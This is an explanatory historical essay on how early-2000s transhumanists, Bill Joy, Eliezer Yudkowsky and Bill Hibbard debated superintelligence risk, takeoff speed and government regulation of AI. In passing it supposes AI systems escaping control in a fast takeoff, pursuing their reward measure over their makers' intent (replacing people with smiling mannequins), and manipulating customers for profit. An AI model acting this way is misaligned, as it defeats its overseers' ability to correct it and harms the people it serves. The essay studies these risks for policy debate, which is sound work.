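# How activists of the early 2000s tried to make government and the public take smarter-than-human AI seriously, and what came of it

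## Who was worried about superhuman machines around 2000, and who had heard of them?

Around 2000, a few dozen programmers, philosophers and technology enthusiasts, many of whom knew each other only through email lists, came to think that people might soon build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines might end human control of the world. Hardly anyone in government or the wider public had heard of the idea, and the group disagreed about whether to change that. Some wanted officials to regulate the work, others feared what officials would do, and a few tried to publicize the idea. A congressional hearing touched on the subject in 2003.

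### The vocabulary

They expected what they called *transhuman intelligence*, meaning any mind well beyond the human range, whether a machine or an enhanced human. One example would be a program that could do a year of a physics department's work in an afternoon. They mostly had machines in mind, and the usual word today is *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

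The *Singularity* is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can follow or steer. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) traced the idea to a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, and then to the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after.

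People disagreed about how fast the intelligence explosion would go. In a *hard takeoff*, AI goes from roughly human level to far above it within hours to months. In a *soft takeoff*, the climb takes years or decades. Hal Finney, a programmer, argued for a soft takeoff in an October 2000 exchange preserved in Eugene Leitl's message *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (2000). Finney reasoned that people of average intelligence evidently cannot work out how to build AI, or somebody would have done it years ago. A machine of average intelligence could not improve itself either, so humans would have to get AI past the human level by their own efforts. Leitl did not accept the premise, since evolution produced humans without having any intelligence.

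Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term *Friendly AI* for an AI built to stay beneficial to humans as it improves itself. For example, a Friendly AI built to cure diseases would still work to benefit patients after rewriting its own program a thousand times. Yudkowsky thought that short lists of rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, would have deadly side effects. In 2002, Bostrom introduced the term *existential risk* for a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. A terrible war would not qualify if people recovered from it. Bostrom put superintelligence and nanotechnology high on his list of such risks.

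### The lists and the institute

The oldest of the meeting places was the Extropian email list. Max More, a British philosophy student in California, and his fellow student Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, naming it for the opposite of entropy. The list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Its members were transhumanists, people who think that humans should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. The sociologist James Hughes wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002) that the main list and its offshoots had attracted thousands of subscribers. In a poll of early 2002, more than 80% of the Extropians who answered were male, more than half were under 30, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists of some kind. On average they expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future in 2017, and only 21% expected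 no such breakthrough.

The Extropians expected superhuman machines without much fear. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who sat on the Extropy Institute's board, said without complaint that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Hughes wrote that Extropians generally dismissed talk of catastrophe, treating the dangers as fixable or worth accepting. He was an officer of a competing organisation and not a neutral witness, but the libertarian majority in the poll helps explain why a campaign for government action would find few recruits among them.

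Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the competing organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, in early 1998 by Bostrom's account (Hughes says 1997). It was more academic and less libertarian, and its founding declaration named the extinction of intelligent life through advanced technology as a possibility. Hughes reported 1,500 "basic members" in March 2002, and Bostrom counted about 3,000 in 2005, in more than 100 countries. Members were interested in human enhancement of every sort, above all longer life, so these figures are a generous upper limit on the number who worried about machines.

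Yudkowsky's own circle was much smaller, and at first it wanted to hasten the Singularity. *LIST: Singularitarians* announced an email list, launched in March 1999, for people who wished to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on another email list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), to 6 February 2000. Supporters and critics argued there about superhuman AI for the next several years. On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Its stated purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". According to the timeline, Yudkowsky concluded sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and from then on he saw speed as a danger.

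The Institute could accept donations from April 2001. Two years later Yudkowsky was still telling SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and good programmers, and it did not get a director until March 2004. As an indication of the money involved, a drive led by the investor Peter Thiel in the winter of 2005–06, more than five years after the founding, matched donations up to $100,000. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, describes people who lived far apart and met in chat rooms. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics. This improved the arguments among people who already knew the subject but gave newcomers little reason to stay.

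Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted governments to regulate intelligent machines and told Yudkowsky so by email. Ben Goertzel was trying to build a general AI himself, and wrote about the Extropians with both interest and alarm. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, had by far the largest audience of the three. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) promised near-immortality through merging with machines, and it frightened one of its readers.

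### Bill Joy's essay

That reader was Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998, left with part of the unpublished book, and felt sure that it understated the dangers. This led him to write *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the cover story of *Wired* magazine's April issue.

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of atoms) and robotics together because all three could produce things that copy themselves. A single germ or machine could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. The new technologies would also require little besides knowledge, while nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, so an individual might do harm that had previously taken a state. Joy feared that genetics could lead to an engineered plague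 and nanotechnology to *grey goo*, an imagined disaster in which self-copying nanomachines consume the living world.

Joy estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for an intelligent robot. From there, he thought, it was a small step to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. He borrowed two arguments about what would then happen to humans. The first came from Moravec, who had compared robots to the placental mammals that crossed from North to South America and wiped out nearly all the marsupials there. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. The second came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil's book quoted. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured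 a friend of Joy's. He thought that machines would not need to seize power, because people would hand over one decision after another to machines that decided better. Eventually people would depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

Neither argument requires a hard takeoff or deals much with what goals a machine would have, which was the problem Yudkowsky had set out to solve. A reader could finish the essay alarmed about robots without having come across the idea of Friendly AI.

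Joy rejected two ways of escaping the danger. Colonists in space might take it with them, and defensive shields against runaway replicators would be about as dangerous as the replicators. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, later extended by international treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admitted that verification would be harder for the new technologies. Companies were developing them for sale, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, and inspections would conflict with trade secrets and privacy.

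Joy's *Wired* cover story drew a large response. The magazine's July letters pages, *Rants & Raves* (2000), reported coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, a comparison in the London *Times* with Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and interest from members of Congress and President Clinton's inner circle. *Wired* was praising its own story, so this account may be somewhat exaggerated. But Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, an eyewitness report on a public discussion that spring with Kurzweil among the speakers, describes a lecture hall and an overflow room that were both full. And one Extropian, who wrote up the 85 printed replies in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), had expected readers to criticise the essay harshly and was disappointed that most were favourable.

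Critics of relinquishment had a stronger case than those who just found Joy gloomy. Gregory Stock of UCLA wrote to *Wired* that only an intrusive, worldwide totalitarian regime could seriously delay these technologies. Kurzweil argued that banning broad fields would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment of particular dangerous lines of work, to gain time to build defences. Joy had admitted that enforcement would be difficult but had not solved the problem, and he never said which AI research he would stop.

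Others doubted that there was anything to stop yet. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), by John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid, argued that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability or common sense of a five-year-old. Brown and Duguid also thought that Joy had ignored society's influence on technology. Futurists in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties slowed the industry to a crawl. Genetically modified food was meeting the same resistance in 2000. These are good examples, though in both cases people resisted something that they could already see, buy or live next to. Brown and Duguid acknowledged that warnings like Joy's help to start such resistance.

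People in the technology business were less receptive to Joy's essay. In a news story reposted to the Nettime mailing list (scot, 2000), the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle said that the market had worked "pretty well so far" and that it was premature to abandon it. The libertarian writer Virginia Postrel, in *Joy, to the World*, treated the essay as a celebrity's childish manifesto. Joy said in the same news story that people are "not very good about reacting to something that hasn't happened yet".

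### What officials and the public knew

Joy also advised the president as co-chairman of the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC), whose papers give a fair idea of how Washington saw computing. In his *Letter to President's Information Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chairmen* (1998), sent that August, President Clinton thanked Joy and his co-chairman, Ken Kennedy, for advice on preserving America's "commanding lead" in computing, on which the country's economic future depended. The committee's final report, *Information Technology Research* (1999), went to the White House the following February, some months after the conversation in the hotel bar. In the covering letter the members urged more federal money for research, including studies of the social and economic effects of information technology. Those studies were the closest official opening for a worry like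 Joy's, though the proposal concerned such effects in general.

Officials knew AI itself as something the government paid for. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, included a chapter on AI that began with Claude Shannon's chess programs. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated appeal for continued funding, David Waltz, a research director at the electronics company NEC, cited software that catches credit card fraud, understands speech on the telephone and notices when a user is in trouble. An official who read such documents would have learned that AI was useful and needed funding.

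There is less evidence about the general public, and people who write to *Wired* don't represent it well. In the exchange of October 2000, the Extropians guessed at how the public would respond. Finney was the optimist. He thought companies would put each improvement to work immediately, so the public would follow the state of the art and argue about intelligent machines long before a superhuman one appeared. Atkins, the Singularity Institute's cofounder, answered "bwhahahaha" and noted that what the public had seen so far was advertising for "intelligent" software packages. Leitl took a middle position and expected people to "perk up" as soon as the field started producing results.

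### Knowing, believing, ranking, acting

Joy was struck by how many people knew of the dangers and stayed quiet. When he pressed them, they told him that experts had already written about the dangers and that his worries were nothing new. Joy answered that "knowing is not a rationale for not acting".

Taking a risk seriously involves four steps, and a person or a government can stop at any of them. *Knowing* of a risk means having heard of it and roughly understood it. *Believing* means thinking that it could really happen. *Ranking* means putting it above other concerns that compete for the same attention and money. *Acting* means adopting binding measures, such as a law, a treaty or an enforceable condition on research funds. A senator who has read Joy's essay knows of the risk. If she also thinks that robots might displace humanity but spends her term on farm subsidies, she believes in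 the risk but hasn't ranked it above her other concerns.

Bill Joy's warning in Wired in 2000 reached a great many people, and some took it seriously. Mel Schwartz, a 1988 Nobel laureate in physics, told the magazine that the problems were probably closer than most people imagined. Several readers who welcomed the warning applied it to dangers other than intelligent machines. Rich Gold of Xerox's research centre worried less about robots than about genetic engineering, which he wanted to treat as about as dangerous as plutonium. The director of Greenpeace Canada wrote about fossil fuels, and a film producer about the automobile. Some organisations also responded, but without binding commitments. The Los Angeles chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility gave Joy an award, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences said that it planned serious studies.

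## Should the government be brought in at all?

Binding measures on AI would have to come from governments, but the people who worried most about superhuman machines disagreed about whether governments should get involved. Yudkowsky thought Congress would make the danger worse, while Hibbard thought disaster was almost certain without a political movement. They argued on SL4 for three weeks in May 2003. Hibbard kept many of the messages on his university web page, some only as extracts he chose, so a few of Yudkowsky's sharpest remarks appear there without the surrounding paragraphs.

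### Yudkowsky's objections to regulation

Yudkowsky was suspicious of regulation before the dispute began. In December 2000 he wrote that political bodies had almost always erred by trying to ban too much technology rather than too little. Michael Butler quoted the message back to him on a mailing list.

Six months later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a near-book-length plan for building a Friendly AI, included a section on the subject (4.2.1 in Hibbard's citation, 6.2.1 in a later reprint). Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to work out how to make an AI Friendly. He thought that if a committee or Congress took over the problem, it would enforce whatever guidelines its members found most plausible.

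Yudkowsky thought he knew what legislators would find plausible. Every compulsory design feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", as if an AI had a natural urge to dominate and its designers had to restrain it. He wanted an AI that would help to correct its makers' mistakes. It would need to be able to rewrite itself, and to treat its programmers' statements about right and wrong as evidence that might be mistaken. He expected legislators to see those abilities as loopholes and close them.

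Yudkowsky also doubted that a law could pick out a safe design. He compared the attempt to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code in self-contained parts. A programmer who doesn't understand modularity will write code that looks modular but probably isn't. Some technical rules are easier to check. One guideline for nanotechnology asked designers to encrypt the blueprint inside any self-copying device, so that a copying error would scramble it. An inspector could confirm fairly easily that they had. Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could write a law on Friendly AI that a court could check in this way and that would also guarantee the AI was Friendly.

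He conceded that a review board might still do some good if it understood the problem better than the least competent of the leading projects. But it would also impose its ideas on all the other projects, and he preferred to trust the researchers who were ahead.

Yudkowsky also didn't want to stir up the public. He expected public disapproval of AI to take the form of a panic about technology, which would produce unworkable policies and discredit research on Friendly AI along with everything else. Like Kurzweil, he expected a ban to leave the work to less responsible people. Meanwhile, computers would keep getting faster, which would make it easier to build an AI but no easier to build a Friendly one, so delay would favour careless builders. His alternative was "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that ought to come first and speeding it up. A few people could start on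 that without winning a vote, and the Singularity Institute had already started.

Much of this depends on the brightest researchers staying in front, and Yudkowsky's own book gives reasons to doubt that they would. He wrote that if differences in funding came to matter more than differences in talent, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. With a large surplus of computing power, a project that skipped the safety work would finish ahead of the others, and humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

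### Hibbard's case for a public movement

Hibbard's attack on the SIAI guidelines was mainly about money. He posted it to SL4 and a second list on 9 May 2003, under the heading *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. In the version on his web page, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he agreed that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas and that many would want to serve everyone, but he did not think they could keep control of those ideas. He thought they would publish them, sell them or develop them for an employer, or else a government would seize the work and forbid publication, as had happened with American cryptography research in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks.

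The owners would then decide what the AIs valued. Hibbard had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward, so whoever defines the reward decides what the program pursues. If a company rewards its AI for profit, the AI will learn whatever brings in profit, including ways of influencing customers that no salesman could manage. Governments would reward political and military power. Hibbard thought the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people.

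He expected the rich and powerful to see the Singularity coming and try to turn it to their advantage. He thought the public had generally protected itself from such people through mass movements and elected governments, and he pointed to the rules on cars, household chemicals and pollution. He wanted a movement for safe AI modeled on the consumer and environmental movements. It would have to be strong enough to force through legislation and set up an agency to monitor AI development.

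On 26 May Hibbard compared three policies a government could adopt. It could ban AI, as Joy had proposed; leave it alone, which Hibbard said the Institute and most of SL4 wanted; or allow it and regulate it. Like Joy's critics, he thought nobody could enforce a ban. He also thought a ban was politically unlikely, because AI would keep creating wealth and relieving people of work, and voters would never agree on where to stop. He believed unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe, and he called regulation "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives".

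The same message argued that science fiction had already taught people to fear intelligent machines. When real machines began to surprise them, many would take fright, "and then politicians will get excited". Politicians would intervene in AI as they had in nuclear power, and their only choice would be between banning it and regulating it. But Hibbard thought that real machine intelligence was decades away, and that regulation would be "counter-productive" until some project came close to it. This made his programme awkward for a movement, because he was asking people to organise in 2003 for a law he did not want passed yet.

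Hibbard also answered SL4 members' objections. Some said that officials were too stupid to understand an AI design. He replied that the government had employed the Manhattan Project scientists who built the atomic bomb, and that the burden would be on designers to satisfy regulators. Others feared that law-abiding projects would fall behind outlaws. Hibbard answered that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections, whereas the government could fund a safe AI project on the scale of the defence budget, then about $400 billion a year. He added that safe AIs could check one another if designs became too complex for human inspectors, though this assumes that the inspectors had judged the early designs correctly.

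He said least about countries that refused to regulate. He called them "a disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies, being richer, would reach the Singularity first.

### Greed or error?

Yudkowsky had replied to the original critique within six hours. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. With enough computing power, people who don't understand intelligence might still produce an AI by brute force, and brute force would not make it Friendly. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, but his concern was that somebody might do it by accident.

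Hibbard feared that if a company built a superhuman AI and set it to maximise profits, the AI would do so and the owners would end up with everything. Yudkowsky feared that the AI would pursue something its builders had never meant by "profits" and would kill everyone, including the owners. He thought anyone fighting over an AI's values was fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

He also argued that there was nothing to fight over. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values, he reasoned, would also know how to give it values that were fair to the whole species. He found it hard to believe that such a person would use the knowledge for something "so small and mean" as profit or military power. Such a person would also understand the Prisoner's Dilemma and find a way to cooperate. In that puzzle, each of two people gains by betraying the other, although both would do better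 if they both cooperated than if they both betrayed.

This was the weakest part of his reply. Knowing how to be fair doesn't make people fair. People who understand the Prisoner's Dilemma still betray each other, and some of the physicists who best understood nuclear fission used it to build bombs.

Hibbard made the opposite mistake. On 16 May he wrote to Durant Schoon, another participant, that the Institute was so afraid of misdefining an AI's supreme goal that it had left the goal vague. He said its guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them exactly, so a powerful company could interpret them however it liked. He called this exploitation by powerful people and institutions "the main danger". But exact wording only helps if it describes the right thing. Yudkowsky admitted that his theory was incomplete and said the guidelines were never meant to bind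 people who didn't want to follow them. He saw no chance of forcing an opponent of Friendly AI to build a Friendly AI.

Greed can also lead to error. Hibbard noticed this on 26 May, when he wrote that even well-meaning institutions might "fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives". A company that skips a month of tests to beat a rival, for example, could cause the kind of accident that Yudkowsky feared. This is a better argument for involving government than a dispute over whose values the AI should have, because the public and the company's owners would both want to prevent the accident, but neither man pursued the argument.

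Yudkowsky's more serious objection was that nobody knew what to require. He argued that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them. On 26 May he challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the odds. Hibbard admitted he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, and offered a draft requiring powerful learning machines to start with human happiness as their only value. The machines would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language.

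Yudkowsky answered that the rule would be fatal, because a machine with that value would behave well only until it was strong enough to replace humans with vast numbers of tiny mannequins that displayed the right expressions. He said that if he ever supported regulation, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would model what makes people happy in the long run, such as family life, freedom and friends, and would not accept dolls as a substitute. Yudkowsky's point was that a machine may understand what people want and still pursue what its reward measures.

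This exchange supported Yudkowsky's view of regulation better than anything he said about Congress. Hibbard had written a book about superintelligent machines and wanted them to serve everybody. If his proposed rule might still kill everyone, a senator who knew less and had a worse motive was unlikely to propose a better one. A senator listening to both men would also have had no obvious way to tell who was right.

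### The six assumptions

In his reply of 10 May, Yudkowsky listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them. Hibbard answered them one by one the next day.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, like any other technology. | He had never said "short-term". Intelligence includes foreseeing the long-term effects of one's behaviour. |
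| An AI's power depends on the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same theory of AI. | Power depends on computers and on the efficiency of algorithms. Nobody has kept important algorithms secret for long, and powerful organisations will have them. |
| No AI will improve itself rapidly or come decisively first. AI enters society a bit at a time. | "Where did this come from?" His book discussed how AIs evolve and how to train young ones. |
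| Anyone can make an AI do anything, and AI morality is an easy problem. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People expect officials to regulate nuclear energy. Regulating AI won't be simple, but AI will be unsafe without it. |
| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and public control over those choices is worth more than the builders' greater competence. | AIs that maximise profit may empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs that seek military victory may kill many people. |

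Several of these answers deny making an assumption but offer nothing to replace it. Hibbard could deny that safe AI was easy, for example, but his agency would still have needed inspectors who could recognise it. The nuclear comparison doesn't solve this problem. A reactor inspector can measure temperature, pressure and radiation, and engineers broadly agree about what a failing reactor looks like, but nobody in 2003 could have given an AI inspector a similar list of things to check.

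The comparison contains a stronger argument, which Hibbard mentioned but did not develop. He wrote that Americans had decided democratically to stop building new nuclear plants because they doubted the plants were safe. They did so without first settling the engineering questions. Similarly, a regulator who cannot tell whether an AI is safe can refuse permission until the designer proves that it is. Yudkowsky had argued that no rule could make a builder safe if he did not understand what he was building, but a rule might still stop him from building it. Yudkowsky would presumably have replied with the argument in *Creating Friendly AI* that the pause would hold only in law-abiding countries while computers got faster everywhere. That objection is about enforcement, which legislators understand better than the morality of machines.

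The assumption about gradual progress mattered most to Yudkowsky. He said he worried about AIs that "go FOOM", meaning they go through a hard takeoff. If a powerful organisation owned a program that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve itself, he might write the problem off as "ordinary politics". In his answer of 11 May, Hibbard did not say how fast he expected AI to improve.

### Ten years or one week

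Goertzel tried to sort out the quarrel on 23 May, in a message that Hibbard quoted three days later. He thought the main division was between people who expected a hard takeoff and those who expected a soft one. In his view, Hibbard was exploring the safeguards that a soft takeoff would allow, such as government regulation and careful peer review, while much of what the Institute said applied to a hard takeoff.

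Two imaginary timelines show what he meant. In the first, AI takes ten years to climb from roughly human level to far above it.

- Year 1: A company demonstrates a machine that can learn most office jobs. Newspapers report it, and Congress holds hearings.
- Year 3: Several companies sell such machines. One machine causes a serious accident, and voters start asking candidates about it.
- Year 5: Congress creates an agency that licenses the largest projects.
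- Year 7: The agency finds that companies are evading its first rule, and rewrites it. Other governments agree to inspections.
- Year 10: The machines far exceed humans, and regulators have had five years to learn from their mistakes.

In the second timeline, the same improvement takes a week.

- Monday: A research team's program becomes about as good as the team at designing AI, and begins to improve itself.
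- Wednesday: It is making changes faster than the team can read them.
- Friday: A worried programmer calls a congressional office. An assistant offers a meeting on Tuesday.
- Sunday: The program is far more intelligent than any human, and people can stop it only if it lets them.

If AI advances slowly, a government can pass a bad law and repair it, but if AI advances fast, even an excellent Congress that started work immediately would be too late. Schoon had written much the same on SL4 about what would happen once a rapid ascent began: "No regulatory guidelines will be able to help us."

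Hibbard accepted that speed mattered but expected a slow takeoff. He thought that years or decades would pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, because difficult technical problems would remain and because good judgement comes from experience. Humans take decades to mature, and he thought a superintelligent machine might learn faster but have more to learn. He also doubted that anyone could hide the first machines for long in a country as open as the United States, with its many whistle-blowers. These reasons are sensible, but none is quantified, and they are almost as consistent with a gap of a few months as with one of decades. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he said was not very reassuring either.

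A hard takeoff lasting one week is also a reason to bring the government in early, rather than wait, as Hibbard wanted, until machines displayed real intelligence. A law passed five years earlier would already be in force when the week began. If it required a licence for any computer above a certain size, and the team needed such a computer, an inspector might already be in the building. But Congress would have to write the law without having seen the kind of machine it was for, and would get no chance to correct it. Yudkowsky's doubts about what legislators understand therefore matter far more in this case than they would if the takeoff lasted ten years.

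In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) credited Goertzel with the question and called it critical. If the interval was very short, he wrote, the people who controlled the machines might control the world before an informed public could settle on a policy. He still hoped for delays, since complex technologies often run into unforeseen problems. But he now said that people should view the creation of a movement "with urgency". This fits the danger better than his 2003 advice, because a movement that starts on the day of the breakthrough will be too late to influence a fast takeoff.

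Goertzel continued to doubt the Institute's view. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he complained that he had never seen its argument clearly laid out, and put together a version himself. In that version, quoted in the blog post *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and humans have little hope of stopping them.

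### Trust in the public

The speed of AI progress was only part of why Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about government. Yudkowsky's remark about ordinary politics suggests that he would have objected much less to regulation if both men had expected the ten-year climb. But he would still have thought that committees choose bad designs and that political bodies ban too much, the second of which he already believed about technology in general.

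If Hibbard had expected the one-week jump, he would have had to give up his timetable, but he would still have asked who had authorised a few programmers to decide humanity's future. On 29 May, under the heading "The consent of the governed", he made an argument that does not depend on how fast a machine improves. People resist changes that others force on them, he wrote, and anyone who respected humanity enough to want a safe Singularity for it should also respect people enough to inform them and obtain their consent.

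Some people on SL4 had little patience with Hibbard's faith in the public. On 21 May Samantha Atkins called it "touching" and wrote that most Americans believe in demons, cannot find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra. Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. He added that people who came to the Singularity with the voters' indignation behind them would lack the humility to survive it. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute.

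In a note he later added to his critique, Hibbard accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process, "based on contempt for the general public". This attitude reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary humans always lead to misery when they get power. He linked to the messages from Atkins and Yudkowsky as evidence.

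The charge fits Atkins's message quite well. Her argument is also poor, because voters who know no chemistry can still elect a government that employs chemists to test medicines. The charge fits Yudkowsky less well. He attacked Congress for not noticing its own ignorance, but he had been nearly as rude about committees of "elderly but distinguished scientists". He doubted that Congress could protect the public's interests, but he took those interests seriously. He wanted an AI that would represent the whole species and keep the human capacity for moral improvement, and he said in *Creating Friendly AI* that the programmers' morality should carry no more weight than anybody else's.

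Hibbard still had a fair complaint, because the public could not vote the Institute's programmers out and would have had to take their word that the machine represented everyone. In his section on regulation, Yudkowsky had warned that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" does not work very well as a social process. He meant this as an argument against would-be regulators, but it applies just as well to a small group that proposes to build the machine everyone's future will depend on, even if the group has no wish to rule.

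Hibbard's trust in government was also conditional. He wrote in his 2005 essay that special interests usually determine policy on questions the public ignores. By his reasoning, involving the government without a public movement would have left AI policy to them.

### Everyone, a majority or one group

The central proposal of Hibbard's 2005 essay was a broad movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines, which would follow public education about machine intelligence. Governments would fund research so that regulated projects could outcompete illegal ones, and would extend the rules through international treaties. The movement would have to find a middle way between people who wanted a ban and those, including the libertarian transhumanists, who wanted no regulation.

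He expected the debate to be chaotic. Voters would hear that intelligent machines might take every job, but also that they might make everyone rich without work. They would hear that armies could fight without risking soldiers' lives, which might make leaders quicker to start wars. His most practical idea was to begin with Social Security, the American public pension system, which a politician could discuss without talking about the end of the world. Its trustees make projections 75 years ahead. They assumed slower growth in productivity, and one proposed remedy was a higher retirement age. If machines were going to do most of the work within those 75 years, both the forecast and the remedy were wrong.

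Hibbard returned to the Institute's plans in December 2005 with *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. The Institute advised people to ignore politics and give it their money and time. Hibbard concluded that it must be counting on building AI before anyone else, which he found hard to imagine with competitors like Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if the Institute won, he thought, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He compared this to the case of George Davida, a Milwaukee professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977 and met opposition from a government that wanted to keep reading foreign codes. The comparison also weakens the case for Hibbard's own plan, which needed an agency to control AI. As he noted himself, cryptographers went on to publish a flood of research and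 the government more or less gave up trying to suppress it.

Yudkowsky explained his side of this choice more carefully in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, where he sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. He considered strategies that need everyone unworkable. Joy's relinquishment, for example, fails if one capable laboratory carries on. He thought strategies that need a majority, such as campaigning for legislation, could succeed, but only with some luck and decades to build a movement, and he warned that the movements in history books are the few that won. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but much easier than changing global politics.

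He added that a majority strategy makes sense for AI only if the first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and if a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Both conditions might hold if takeoff lasted ten years. If it lasted a week, the first AI could have its full effect before any others existed, and the outcome would depend on the group that built it. Takeoff speed therefore determines which kind of strategy can work and how much time Congress has.

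However, a local strategy cannot protect anyone if a careless group finishes before the careful one. Hibbard had raised this problem in a May 2006 email, *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He asked whether the Institute intended to build AI before any other organisation and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government action? Yudkowsky later came to support an international treaty.

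## What could a government have been asked to do?

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity "if the government attempted to enforce it". This was hard because a rule that would work if everyone obeyed it may still do harm if officials misapply it, or if only the careful researchers comply. Yudkowsky claimed, in a passage that Hibbard quoted in his answer, that every supporter of AI regulation had so far failed to meet the challenge.

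The challenge was fair, because a campaign that asks only for "regulation" gives a politician nothing specific to do. Suppose a constituent persuades a congresswoman's aide that machines may one day end human control of the world, and the aide asks what the congresswoman should do about it. If the constituent can't answer, the congresswoman has no bill to sponsor, and voters can't judge her at the next election by how she voted on one. She may not act even if she believes in the risk and ranks it highly.

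Neither side had a specific request ready for government. Hibbard had called for a movement and a monitoring agency before writing any of the agency's rules. The Institute preferred "selective support", which did not depend on a law. Later writers were little more specific. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a summary of the arguments from the following decade, called several authors who wanted AI research regulated "vague on the details". One of the more definite ideas it mentioned was Yampolskiy and Fox's 2012 proposal to copy the boards that review medical and social research at universities.

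### A rule in one sentence

Hibbard answered on 29 May 2003 with a rule for any artifact that implemented "learning" and could perform at least N mathematical operations a second. The machine's "only initial reinforcement value" had to be human happiness, and any values it acquired later had to develop from pursuing that reward.

A system counted as learning if its responses to inputs changed over time. Happiness was defined as the output of a second program that experts on human behaviour would train to recognise happy people by sight and sound.

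The definition of learning is broad enough to cover a spam filter, so the rule's scope depended mostly on the speed limit, N. Hibbard wanted N high enough to leave ordinary programs alone and low enough that any machine much more intelligent than a human would exceed it. Based on various experts' opinions, he guessed 10^15, or a million billion. Weather forecasting needs fast computers, but most weather models don't learn, so they would be exempt at any speed. Harmless learning programs above the limit could get exemptions case by case, with inspections to verify how people were using the programs. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

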